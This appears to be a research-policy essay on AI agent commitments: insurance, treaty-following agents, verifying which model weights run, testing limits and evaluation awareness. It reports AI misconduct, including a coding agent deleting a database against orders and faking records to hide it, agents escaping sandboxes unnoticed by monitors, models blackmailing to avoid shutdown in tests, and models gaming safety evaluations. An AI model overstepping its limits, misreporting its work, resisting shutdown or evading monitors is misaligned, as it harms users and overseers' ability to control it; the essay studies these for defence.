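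Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident in the United States, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for anything beyond that. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could demand safety measures in return for its backing.

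### Causes that nobody can prove

An exclusion for the underlying model works only if someone can tell whether the model was at fault. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes a likely dispute in which the business blames the developer, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly or gave it too much access. An investigator can rerun the same instructions on the bare model to see whether the error recurs, then check the data and instructions the business added. This requires detailed logs, and Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion practically unenforceable without them.

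Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a customer's database after the customer told it to change nothing, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the loss. A log that the agent can edit would be poor evidence in a claim over such a loss, so logs should be kept where the agent cannot reach them.

A trigger based on a measurement avoids much of this difficulty. If a policy pays whenever accuracy falls below 95%, nobody has to establish why it fell. Other triggers leave room for dispute. In one of its examples, Munich Re insures a bank's property-valuation model against mistakes "that a human valuer would not have made". Whenever the model overvalued a house, the bank and the insurer would have to agree on whether a competent human valuer would have made the same mistake.

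### Insured companies that take less care

Insurance can make losses more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its agents' mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. In the running example, the developer could spend 3 to raise the chance that its agents comply from 0.8 to 0.9. If it has promised to pay 40 after a breach and an insurer covers that payment for a fixed premium of 12, it will not spend the 3. If the insurer instead tests the agents and lowers the premium to 7.25 when they improve, the developer saves 4.75, which is more than the 3 it spends.

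Insurers can also set a deductible, which leaves the first part of every loss with the customer, or refuse a claim if the customer has broken the policy's safety rules. They can audit the customer and decline to renew the policy if it does not fix the problems they find. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

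It is less clear how much such measures reduce harm. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. But the insured companies may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers would have turned away some of the worst risks. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurance improves security, and that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. A promisee would want that information after a breach. Trout and two of the colleagues also work for AIUC, which profits if companies believe that insurance makes agents safer.

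In his own article, Trout expects insurers to improve safety most for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, since the market already punishes sellers whose products harm their buyers. He proposes requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters and so would have a reason to insist on inspecting their precautions. But the members would also be competitors and might not want to show one another how their models work.

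## Proposals to build AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some legal scholars would rather build AI agents that refuse to break agreements than rely on insurance to pay for the damage afterward. Governments and companies could then sign agreements that they would not trust today. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe made the underlying argument in 2022. He argued that a state or company can act only through its agents, so if it cannot show that they will carry out an order to comply, the other side has little reason to sign.

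In O'Keefe's example, two firms, X and Y, lead the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. They consider splitting the eventual profits if both adopt minimum safety measures, so that neither gains much by rushing. X declines to sign because it worries about the AI that Y will own by the time there are profits to split. If Y has told this AI to maximize the value of Y's shares, it might create a second agent that secretly earns money and mails checks to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have trouble reaching it even after finding out. Y's AI might also corrupt the courts, leaving X with a good claim that it cannot afford to pursue.

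Y may have made its offer sincerely. But Y's owners would profit from this breach, whereas OpenAI gained nothing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Y therefore has little reason to pay for the control that would prevent the breach. X could also never rule out that Y had secretly hoped for it.

O'Keefe proposed that the two firms add six terms to their agreement:

1. Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, uses, deploys or benefits from must be "law-following", meaning that it refuses to break the law.
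2. A neutral third party, bound to confidentiality, may inspect each firm's agents and their development on the other's behalf.
3. Both firms instruct their agents to assume that the agreement binds them.
4. Both firms generally cause all their agents to give the agreement full effect.
5. In a legal dispute between the firms, neither uses AI unless the other has free and equal access to the same AI.
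6. Where the text is ambiguous, the reading that constrains the agents and their owners more prevails.

The agents are given this instruction because an agent that only obeys the law might not consider itself bound by a contract its owner signed. O'Keefe thought the result would probably still leave loopholes. Y can admit an inspector or share its AI lawyer regardless of what its agents do. But Y needs control over its agents to ensure that they really follow the law, so the deal still depends on somebody knowing how to build agents that do.

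### An agent that puts a treaty above its orders

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, apply the idea to governments. Their proposed agent follows its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. They contrast it with a "henchman", an agent that is loyal to its government, indifferent to law, and willing to break a treaty unasked whenever it thinks a breach would help. Other governments would struggle to tell such a breach from one that had been ordered, and might assume it was ordered. A government that intends to comply would therefore lose credibility just by using henchmen.

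Human officials also break treaties against orders, but some would refuse an appalling order or leak it to the press, and many fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. A loyal AI agent has fewer of these restraints. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

In the version described in most detail, the agent works through the treaty in its written reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for provisions the step might breach and considers plausible readings of each. If the text leaves the question open, it consults related law or tribunal rulings. It then estimates the chance that the step would be a breach, and refuses if that chance exceeds an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define. A full legal analysis of every mouse click would be impractical, so agents might use rules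 of thumb for routine work, as law-abiding people do, or look up how other agents resolved similar cases.

The risk of a breach that agents may accept determines whether a government is promising never to break the treaty or to break it only rarely. Suppose agents refuse any step with more than a 5% chance of being a breach, and a government's agents consider 100 doubtful steps a year, each with a 4% chance. They will take all 100 and breach the treaty about four times a year, even though every agent is working as designed. A limit of 0.1% would prevent those breaches, but the agents would also refuse about 96 lawful steps. A government that expects its rival's agents to be less strict will not want the lower limit.

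Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that such agents could make it nearly impossible to revoke promises to share the benefits of AI. That seems too optimistic, because an agent's refusal can keep a ban, such as one on attacking power grids, but is a poor way to keep a promise to act. If a government has promised poorer countries a share of its AI profits, it can break the promise by giving the agent other work, and the agent's refusal would not send those countries any money.

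Reliable agents would also make the rare accidental violation more damaging. A government that has convinced its rivals that its agents cannot break a treaty will struggle to explain the first violation as an accident. Similarly, an attack by extremists does more to discredit moderate leaders who seem able to control them.

### Who decides what the treaty means

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out international law's default rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter must read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose", and consider how the parties have since applied the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi see nothing in these rules that excludes an AI interpreter, but they warn that a government could plant false evidence of how states have applied a treaty, which the other side's agents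 would then find. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Restricting agents to an authenticated record of the parties' practice would make it harder to deceive them this way.

An honest agent must still choose between the best reading of a treaty clause and a weaker one that a lawyer could defend. Government lawyers often argue for the weaker reading when it suits their government, and Maas and Olasunkanmi think states are unlikely to deploy agents that disregard their interests. If each side's agents slightly favor their own government, each government will see the other's agents do things that its own would refuse to do, and may take this for cheating.

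One remedy is to attach a tribunal to the treaty and have the agents follow its rulings. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is a precedent for such a tribunal. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases before any agent encounters them. People would still make the final decisions, but governments may withdraw from the treaty if the rulings stray too far from what they intended.

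Some rules are hard for even a willing agent to apply. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss the rule that an attack in war must not harm civilians out of proportion to its military advantage. By one account, that advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. An autonomous weapon that reads the rule too loosely will kill civilians, while one that reads it too strictly may refuse a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who rely on it. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Legislators and diplomats often write rules assuming that someone will use judgment in applying them. A treaty for agents would do better to forbid acts that are easy to recognize, such as entering a listed computer network.

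### When the agent's act becomes the state's

If an agent breaks the treaty anyway, the injured government will want to know whether the state that deployed it is responsible. The standard reference on this question is a set of articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, completed in 2001. Under the articles, responsibility does not generally depend on whether the state meant to do wrong. Article 7 makes a state responsible for the acts of its organs, and of others who exercise its authority, even when they exceed that authority or disobey instructions. If the American major at Kunsan had bombed China against orders, the United States would have been responsible under this rule.

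It is less clear that software's actions count as acts of state. The Commission's commentary says that an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that "some" human action is easy to show, since a person will usually have deployed the agent or written its instructions. They advise against making agents persons under international law because that would make the state's responsibility less clear. Air Canada similarly tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot by treating it as a separate entity.

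Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest several other ways to hold a state responsible for what its AI agents do. An agent might count as part of the state because it depends completely on the state's computing power. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for anyone acting on its instructions or under its control, and under Article 11 for conduct that it adopts as its own. The argument from control is hard to reconcile with a proposal that exists because governments cannot be sure what their agents will do. Maas and Olasunkanmi answer that a state controls its agents in the legal sense because it can halt them at any moment. This is less convincing when nobody notices in time, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended.

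The simplest solution is for the treaty to make each state responsible for its AI agents' actions. An agent could then no longer argue that the treaty doesn't apply to it because it isn't a state. The clause would work much like strict liability for companies, because a government could no longer escape responsibility by calling a violation an accident.

### What the agents cannot yet do

Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledged in 2025 that AI agents were probably still too brittle and unreliable for their proposal. The agents' knowledge of the law is a smaller obstacle. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in that year's Jessup competition, an international contest for law students. The judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weak. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025,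 whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022.

A larger problem is that an agent's stated legal reasoning may not determine its action. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation. The models correctly described how lawyers establish such a rule and gave plausible answers. But further questioning revealed that the models had not used that method and had relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by nonprofits. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a model giving legal advice would tend to find that what the user wants to do is lawful. Training that punishes a model for writing down a bad intention can teach it to leave the intention out of its written reasoning.

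As models improve, an agent's decisions may also depend less on its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An agent like that could choose an action first and then write the treaty analysis as a formality.

Another difficulty is that a team of agents might do what the treaty forbids even though each agent's step is lawful by itself. Each agent might conclude that any breach is the fault of the others.

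### Whether training makes a model follow a document

Developers already train models on documents that resemble a treaty in some ways. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a 20,000-word description of the model's values and character that plays a direct role in its training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, *Scaling Laws*). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well different kinds of training carry over to situations the training did not cover. They put models into fictional dilemmas, such as one where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and counted how often the models misbehaved.

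| What the model learned from | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 22% | About 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs | 65% (blackmail only) | 19% (blackmail only) |

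The advice conversations were very different from the test because the person had the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Training on them still worked as well as training on the best examples that imitated the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much data. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on near-copies of the test improved the test score but not behavior on separate audits.

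The documents and stories helped even though they did not target the dilemmas in the test. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. If training on treaties works the same way, a government should train its agents on the reasons for each article as well as on examples of compliance. This would fit the Vienna Convention, which requires interpreters to consider a treaty's purpose.

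Nearly every moral code forbids blackmail, but many treaty rules are binding only because the parties agreed to them. A model that has learned not to blackmail anyone might therefore still exceed a limit on computing power by 2%. Even a 1% failure rate is high for an agent that often has an incentive to break the rules. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. They add that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

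Other evidence on how far such training generalizes is mixed. Lindsey writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In that study, AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these faults, and a treaty matters most in a crisis nobody has practiced for.

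Claude's record in 2026 is another reason for caution. Claude intruded into outside systems during security tests in which its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these intrusions to poor operational security, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning. An agent prone to motivated reasoning would be dangerous to trust with interpreting a treaty, because almost any clause can be read in a way that suits the agent's task.

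### A government that may change its mind

A government can retrain its AI agents even if they follow a treaty perfectly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A government that wants to break the treaty could therefore first retrain its agents to stop following it.

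Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival if AI gave it overwhelming power. They think AI may not make such dominance possible, but a rival might fear it and attack before the United States achieved it, much like the declining state in Powell's model. The United States could reassure the rival with a costly signal, an action that involves a sacrifice that reveals what a government wants or changes what it will want later. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal.

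| Signal | When the government pays | Does keeping the promise avoid or recover the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | A deposit that the government forfeits if it breaks the promise |

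Troops and bases usually signal that a government is willing to fight. A promise of restraint is harder to support, because an aggressive government has even more reason to appear peaceful than a restrained one. Suppose a restrained government would gain 20 by avoiding a preventive attack. An aggressive one would gain the same 20, plus 100 from dominating its rivals afterwards. It would accept any loss that the restrained government would accept, so sunk and installment costs can't show which kind of government is making the promise. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise can make the promise credible, but in this example the penalty must exceed 100.

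Large gains in power make such a cost hard to set. If dominance turned out to be worth 1,000, a deposit of 150 would no longer deter the country, and AI might make it so rich that it would hardly miss the money. Public pledges would also deter less, since a country that no longer needs the others has less to fear from a bad reputation. Patell and Guest also worry that intentions change. A new government may want different things, so even a signal that perfectly reveals what the current government wants is little evidence of what its successor will want. Great power may also change the ambitions of people who were sincere when they promised restraint.

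These problems are worst if the rival is certain that dominance is coming. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 30% chance that AI makes dominance possible, a 50% chance that the United States gets there first, and a 40% chance that it would then abuse its position. Multiplying these gives an overall danger of 6%. If the rival would attack only when the danger exceeded 5%, lowering its estimate of abuse to 30% would prevent an attack, because the danger would fall to 4.5%. Several imperfect signals together might lower the estimate that far.

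Patell and Guest's more ambitious idea is a "foreclosure guarantee", a step that makes it impossible or nearly impossible for the country taking it to use AI to overpower others. The United States could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them. A rival that believed such a guarantee could rely on it whoever won the next American election.

These proposals face serious obstacles. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and users regularly find ways around the refusals that developers train in. Rivals would also have to establish that the known models were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even an AI that helped only with ordinary science might produce inventions that the government could then put to military use without the AI. Blocking all research with military uses would give up much of the technology's value.

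AI models also help build their successors. A model could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the guarantee, but every generation would have to pass the refusal on. If each handover succeeded 95% of the time, the guarantee would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten handovers.

Patell and Guest also propose a much more modest step, which they compare to treaty-following AI. American developers could add a clause to their model specifications on respecting other countries' sovereignty, and an official process could make the clause harder to remove. This would guarantee nothing, but removing the clause would take some time and involve people who might object or tell someone.

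### Binding agents to a mistake

The harder a commitment is to undo, the more it matters that its terms are right. The US nuclear orders that Johnson's advisers wanted to correct in 1968 were dangerous because commanders would have obeyed them. Patell and Guest acknowledge a similar risk in guarantees that pass from one generation of AI to the next. Developers may need to change a model's goals to correct a dangerous fault, but such a guarantee would be designed to resist change. Someone could also use the same technique to make malicious or badly chosen principles permanent.

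Most promises do not need to last forever. Patell and Guest note that rivals may need reassurance only until they catch up in AI or gain some other advantage. A treaty could therefore expire after a few years unless the parties renewed it. It could also require both governments' consent for any change, which would let them correct mistakes together while preventing either from releasing its own agents from the treaty alone. If one government could withdraw after a year's notice, its rival would have a year to prepare, which would be enough only if the balance of power shifted more slowly than that.

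Maas and Olasunkanmi offer two ways to keep the agents' rules up to date. The tribunal could change its interpretation over time, so that the agents would not stay bound by the original negotiators' assumptions. Agents could also connect to a certified server that supplies the treaty's restrictions while they work. The parties could then correct an error in one place without retraining every model, although an intruder who took over the server could change the rules for every agent at once.

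A treaty that only bans actions also lets each government keep an off switch, because agents that are shut down comply with the bans. This is a good reason to begin with bans. If a treaty required agents to help defend an ally, a government that found a dangerous fault in them during a war would have to leave them running or break its promise.

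## What an outsider can verify about a model's behaviour

If a government promises to use only treaty-following agents, its rivals will want to check. So will a customer whose supplier promises a well-behaved model. They may want to know which weights the developer is running, what instructions the model received, what it did with them, and how it will act in new situations. Behaviour in new situations is the hardest to check, and most of the promises that matter are about it.

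*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) started much of this work. It argued that AI companies' ethics principles were too vague for outsiders to hold anyone to them, and asked developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can gather evidence about. It pointed out that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, norms and institutions around them, not the manufacturer's publicity. Its proposals included outside audits, detailed logs and secure hardware, but it conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

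### Which weights are running

A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely. *TOPLOC* (2025) notes that a provider could also secretly retrain the model or add hidden instructions to every prompt. Some providers change a model's behaviour by accident. A bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks made its model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

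An outsider can give a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and compare the answers, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the models differ. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, and these small differences build up. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

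Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, devised a check that allows for rounding:

1. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every candidate, the software adds random noise to the scores, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The noise comes from a number called a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce it. The provider and the verifier use the same seed.
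2. The provider answers the prompt as usual.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its trusted copy in a single pass, adds the same noise, and sees which token its copy would have picked at each position.
4. If the tokens match, that position scores zero. If they differ, it scores the gap between the two tokens' totals, up to a cap. A gap of 0.01 looks like rounding, while a gap of 5 suggests another model or another seed.
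5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest providers produce.

With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three openly available models, using about a million tokens from each setup and measuring detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They detected heavy quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest providers of the largest model used a mixture of chips, the standard score could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness. Other ways of combining the scores did detect it.

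The check adds nothing to the provider's costs, and the verifier pays a few dollars per million tokens to run a model. A cryptographic proof would give a stronger guarantee, but one recent system takes about 2,650 seconds per token, or about nine days for a 300-token answer.

The method's main limitation is that the verifier needs the weights. Customers of a closed model do not have them, though a developer could give a copy to an inspector it trusts. The verifier also needs the seed and the provider's method of picking tokens. Without a shared seed, the verifier can request answers with the randomness switched off, but a dishonest provider could run the right model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. The experiments changed a model's precision and settings but not its training, so they do not show how many tokens a verifier would need to catch a developer that had quietly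 retrained a model to behave differently.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a stricter approach that removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. If the model, type of chip, prompt, seed and settings are the same, the output is identical to the last bit, so a single mismatch is enough to start a dispute. The provider therefore cannot mix hardware.

A perfect match shows only that the provider ran the declared model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would presumably have passed such a check, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI was running weights other than those it meant to test.

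### What the model did

An inspector can use the same replay to check a log. If the log contains the prompt, the seed and the answer, the inspector can confirm that the declared model would have given that answer to that prompt. If the developer left hidden instructions out of the log, the replay will usually produce different tokens from those in the logged answer.

*TOPLOC* and some other methods do not use a shared seed. Instead, the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Fingerprints are very sensitive, and the version that Karvonen and colleagues built can detect heavy quantization from two tokens. But a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it, and send a valid fingerprint. A shared seed that the provider did not choose makes this easier to catch, because invented text would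 be unlikely to match what the model would have picked with that seed.

Agents' logs are harder to check than chatbots' because agents act on things outside the model. An inspector can replay a log to confirm that an agent would have written a certain command after reading a certain web page, but not that the page was real or that the command did what the log records. To check those, the inspector needs records kept by someone else, such as the bank or website the agent was dealing with.

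A developer could also leave whole runs out of the log, and the remaining runs would still replay perfectly. For example, replaying the losses of control that OpenAI disclosed would not have revealed the others that California alleges it did not disclose. To find missing runs, an inspector would have to account for the developer's computing power, which is why proposals for international agreements emphasize counting chips and data centers.

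Even a complete log is useful only if somebody can tell what the agent was doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) studied this at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. In one experiment, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

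Reading a model's reasoning would help, but models need to write out less of it than they used to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, without showing any work. The best earlier model could do this only with six-minute problems. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

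### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Replays and logs cover only a model's past behaviour. To predict how it will act, an outsider mostly has to test it, and the number of tests it passes limits what anyone can conclude.

Suppose a model fails each test with probability r, independently of the others. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This probability falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so an inspector who has seen the model pass all n tests can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

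| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 10 |

One failure in n tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so an inspector who wanted a limit of one in a million would need about 4.7 million tests in all, rather than the three million that are enough when none fail. Short questions are cheap enough for this, since three million at ten cents each would cost $300,000. If each test is a day's work for an agent and costs $50, three million would cost $150 million, and the developer may release a new version before the tests are finished.

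The tests must also be independent. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, for example, has 25 scenarios. An inspector could run each one 120,000 times to reach three million runs, but if a model's behaviour depends only on the scenario, this amounts to 25 tests. Passing them all would show only that the model fails in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the tests resemble real use. A developer can draw customer service tests from last month's conversations, but nobody has a sample of next year's international crises. Passing three million tests on ordinary work is therefore weak evidence that an agent would keep a treaty during a crisis.

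### Tests that the model recognizes

Even realistic tests can mislead because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it may be in a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网. Changing suppliers is unlikely to help for long, since Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

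The worst case for the inspector is a model that always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If the model suspected 96% of three million tests, only the other 120,000 would show how it acts in use. The limit on its failure rate would then be one in 40,000 instead of one in a million, and the inspector would need 75 million tests to get back to one in a million. This calculation assumes that the model mentions every suspicion. If it also suspected the remaining 4% without saying so, the tests would set no limit on its failure rate in use.

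It is unclear how close current models come to this worst case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, the real cheating rate of a model like Fable 5.2 could be almost five times the rate measured in tests.

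By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that models behaved worse in safety tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations, and all six showed this gap. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming an objective for the evaluation changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect objectives had opposite effects.

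The two findings may be compatible, because peralice added a line telling the model both that it was taking a benchmark and roughly what the benchmark measured. But an outsider who doesn't know how a model interprets a test's purpose can't tell whether the result overstates or understates how well the model behaves. OpenAI can compare tests with real use because it has records of both, while most outsiders have only the tests.

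A model's awareness that it may be in a test weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated.

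### What a model's internals can add

A model may not write down its suspicion that it is being tested, so researchers also look for it in the model's activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that interpret the model's internal activity. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36%.

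This is much lower than 96%, partly because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without acting differently as a result. If an inspector could trust the readings, it could discard 43% of the three million tests. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 1.8 in a million, far lower than one in 40,000. But the readings would have to catch nearly every case in which awareness affected the model's behaviour. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

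Internal methods have done fairly well at finding goals that researchers planted. Taylor writes, in a personal comment, that if a model has a hidden goal and is aware of it, researchers can usually find it by examining the model's internals or by writing the start of its reply and letting it continue. He warns that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming, as models get better at subversion and at recognizing their situation. A planted goal is also easier to find than a tendency that appears once in a million runs, because the researchers know there is something to look for.

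Outsiders can rarely use these methods, which need access to the model's internals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on METR's behalf, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It redacted nothing, METR did not change its conclusions, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of future reviews to differ. Still, reviewers who see only a report can check whether its reasoning is coherent, but they have to trust its measurements.

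### What agents could promise if their code were readable

Much stronger promises would be possible if outsiders could read a model as easily as a short program. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz showed how much stronger they could be. In his setup, each player writes a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's text before choosing.

Suppose two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Without readable programs, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. Now let both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." They both earn 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz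 proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

The result assumes that each program sees the other's complete text, that this text is what runs, and that the program does exactly what its text prescribes. Closed models fail the first condition. A replay check could help with the second, and comparing two sets of weights is easy even if nobody understands them. The third is a problem because nobody can tell from billions of weights that two copies of a model will cooperate, as anyone can from the two-sentence program above. Two developers could therefore establish that they were running identical models without learning whether those models would cooperate. The developers might also have given the models different instructions, which would have to count as part of the program.

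In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä doubts for similar reasons that program equilibrium suits AI systems built with current methods. Researchers have mapped the connections between a worm's 302 neurons but still cannot use the map to explain most of the worm's behaviour, and AI models are vastly larger networks. Leskelä suggests that AI systems could instead jointly build an arbitrator, with far more computing power than any of them, solely to judge whether their commitments were sincere. The arbitrator would be expensive and might still fail to understand the other systems.

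### When the check is slightly wrong

Real checks are sometimes wrong, and in 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even a tiny chance of error can, in theory, destroy the value of a commitment. In an invented example of his argument, a developer earns 6 if a customer relies on its model and 2 if the customer declines. Proper safety training costs the developer 1. As in the running example, the customer gains 10 from a safe model, loses 40 from an unsafe one and needs to be 80% sure the model is safe before relying on it. The example assumes for now that training always makes the model safe and that skipping it always leaves the model unsafe. If the customer can see whether the developer did the training, the developer does it and earns 5.

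Now suppose the customer sees only a test result that is wrong 1% of the time. If the customer is certain that the developer did the training, it will dismiss a bad result as an error and rely on the model anyway. But then the developer can skip the training and earn 6, so the customer was wrong to be certain. If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcome is that the developer skips the training, the customer declines whatever the result, and the developer earns 2. The same is true if the error rate is one in a million.

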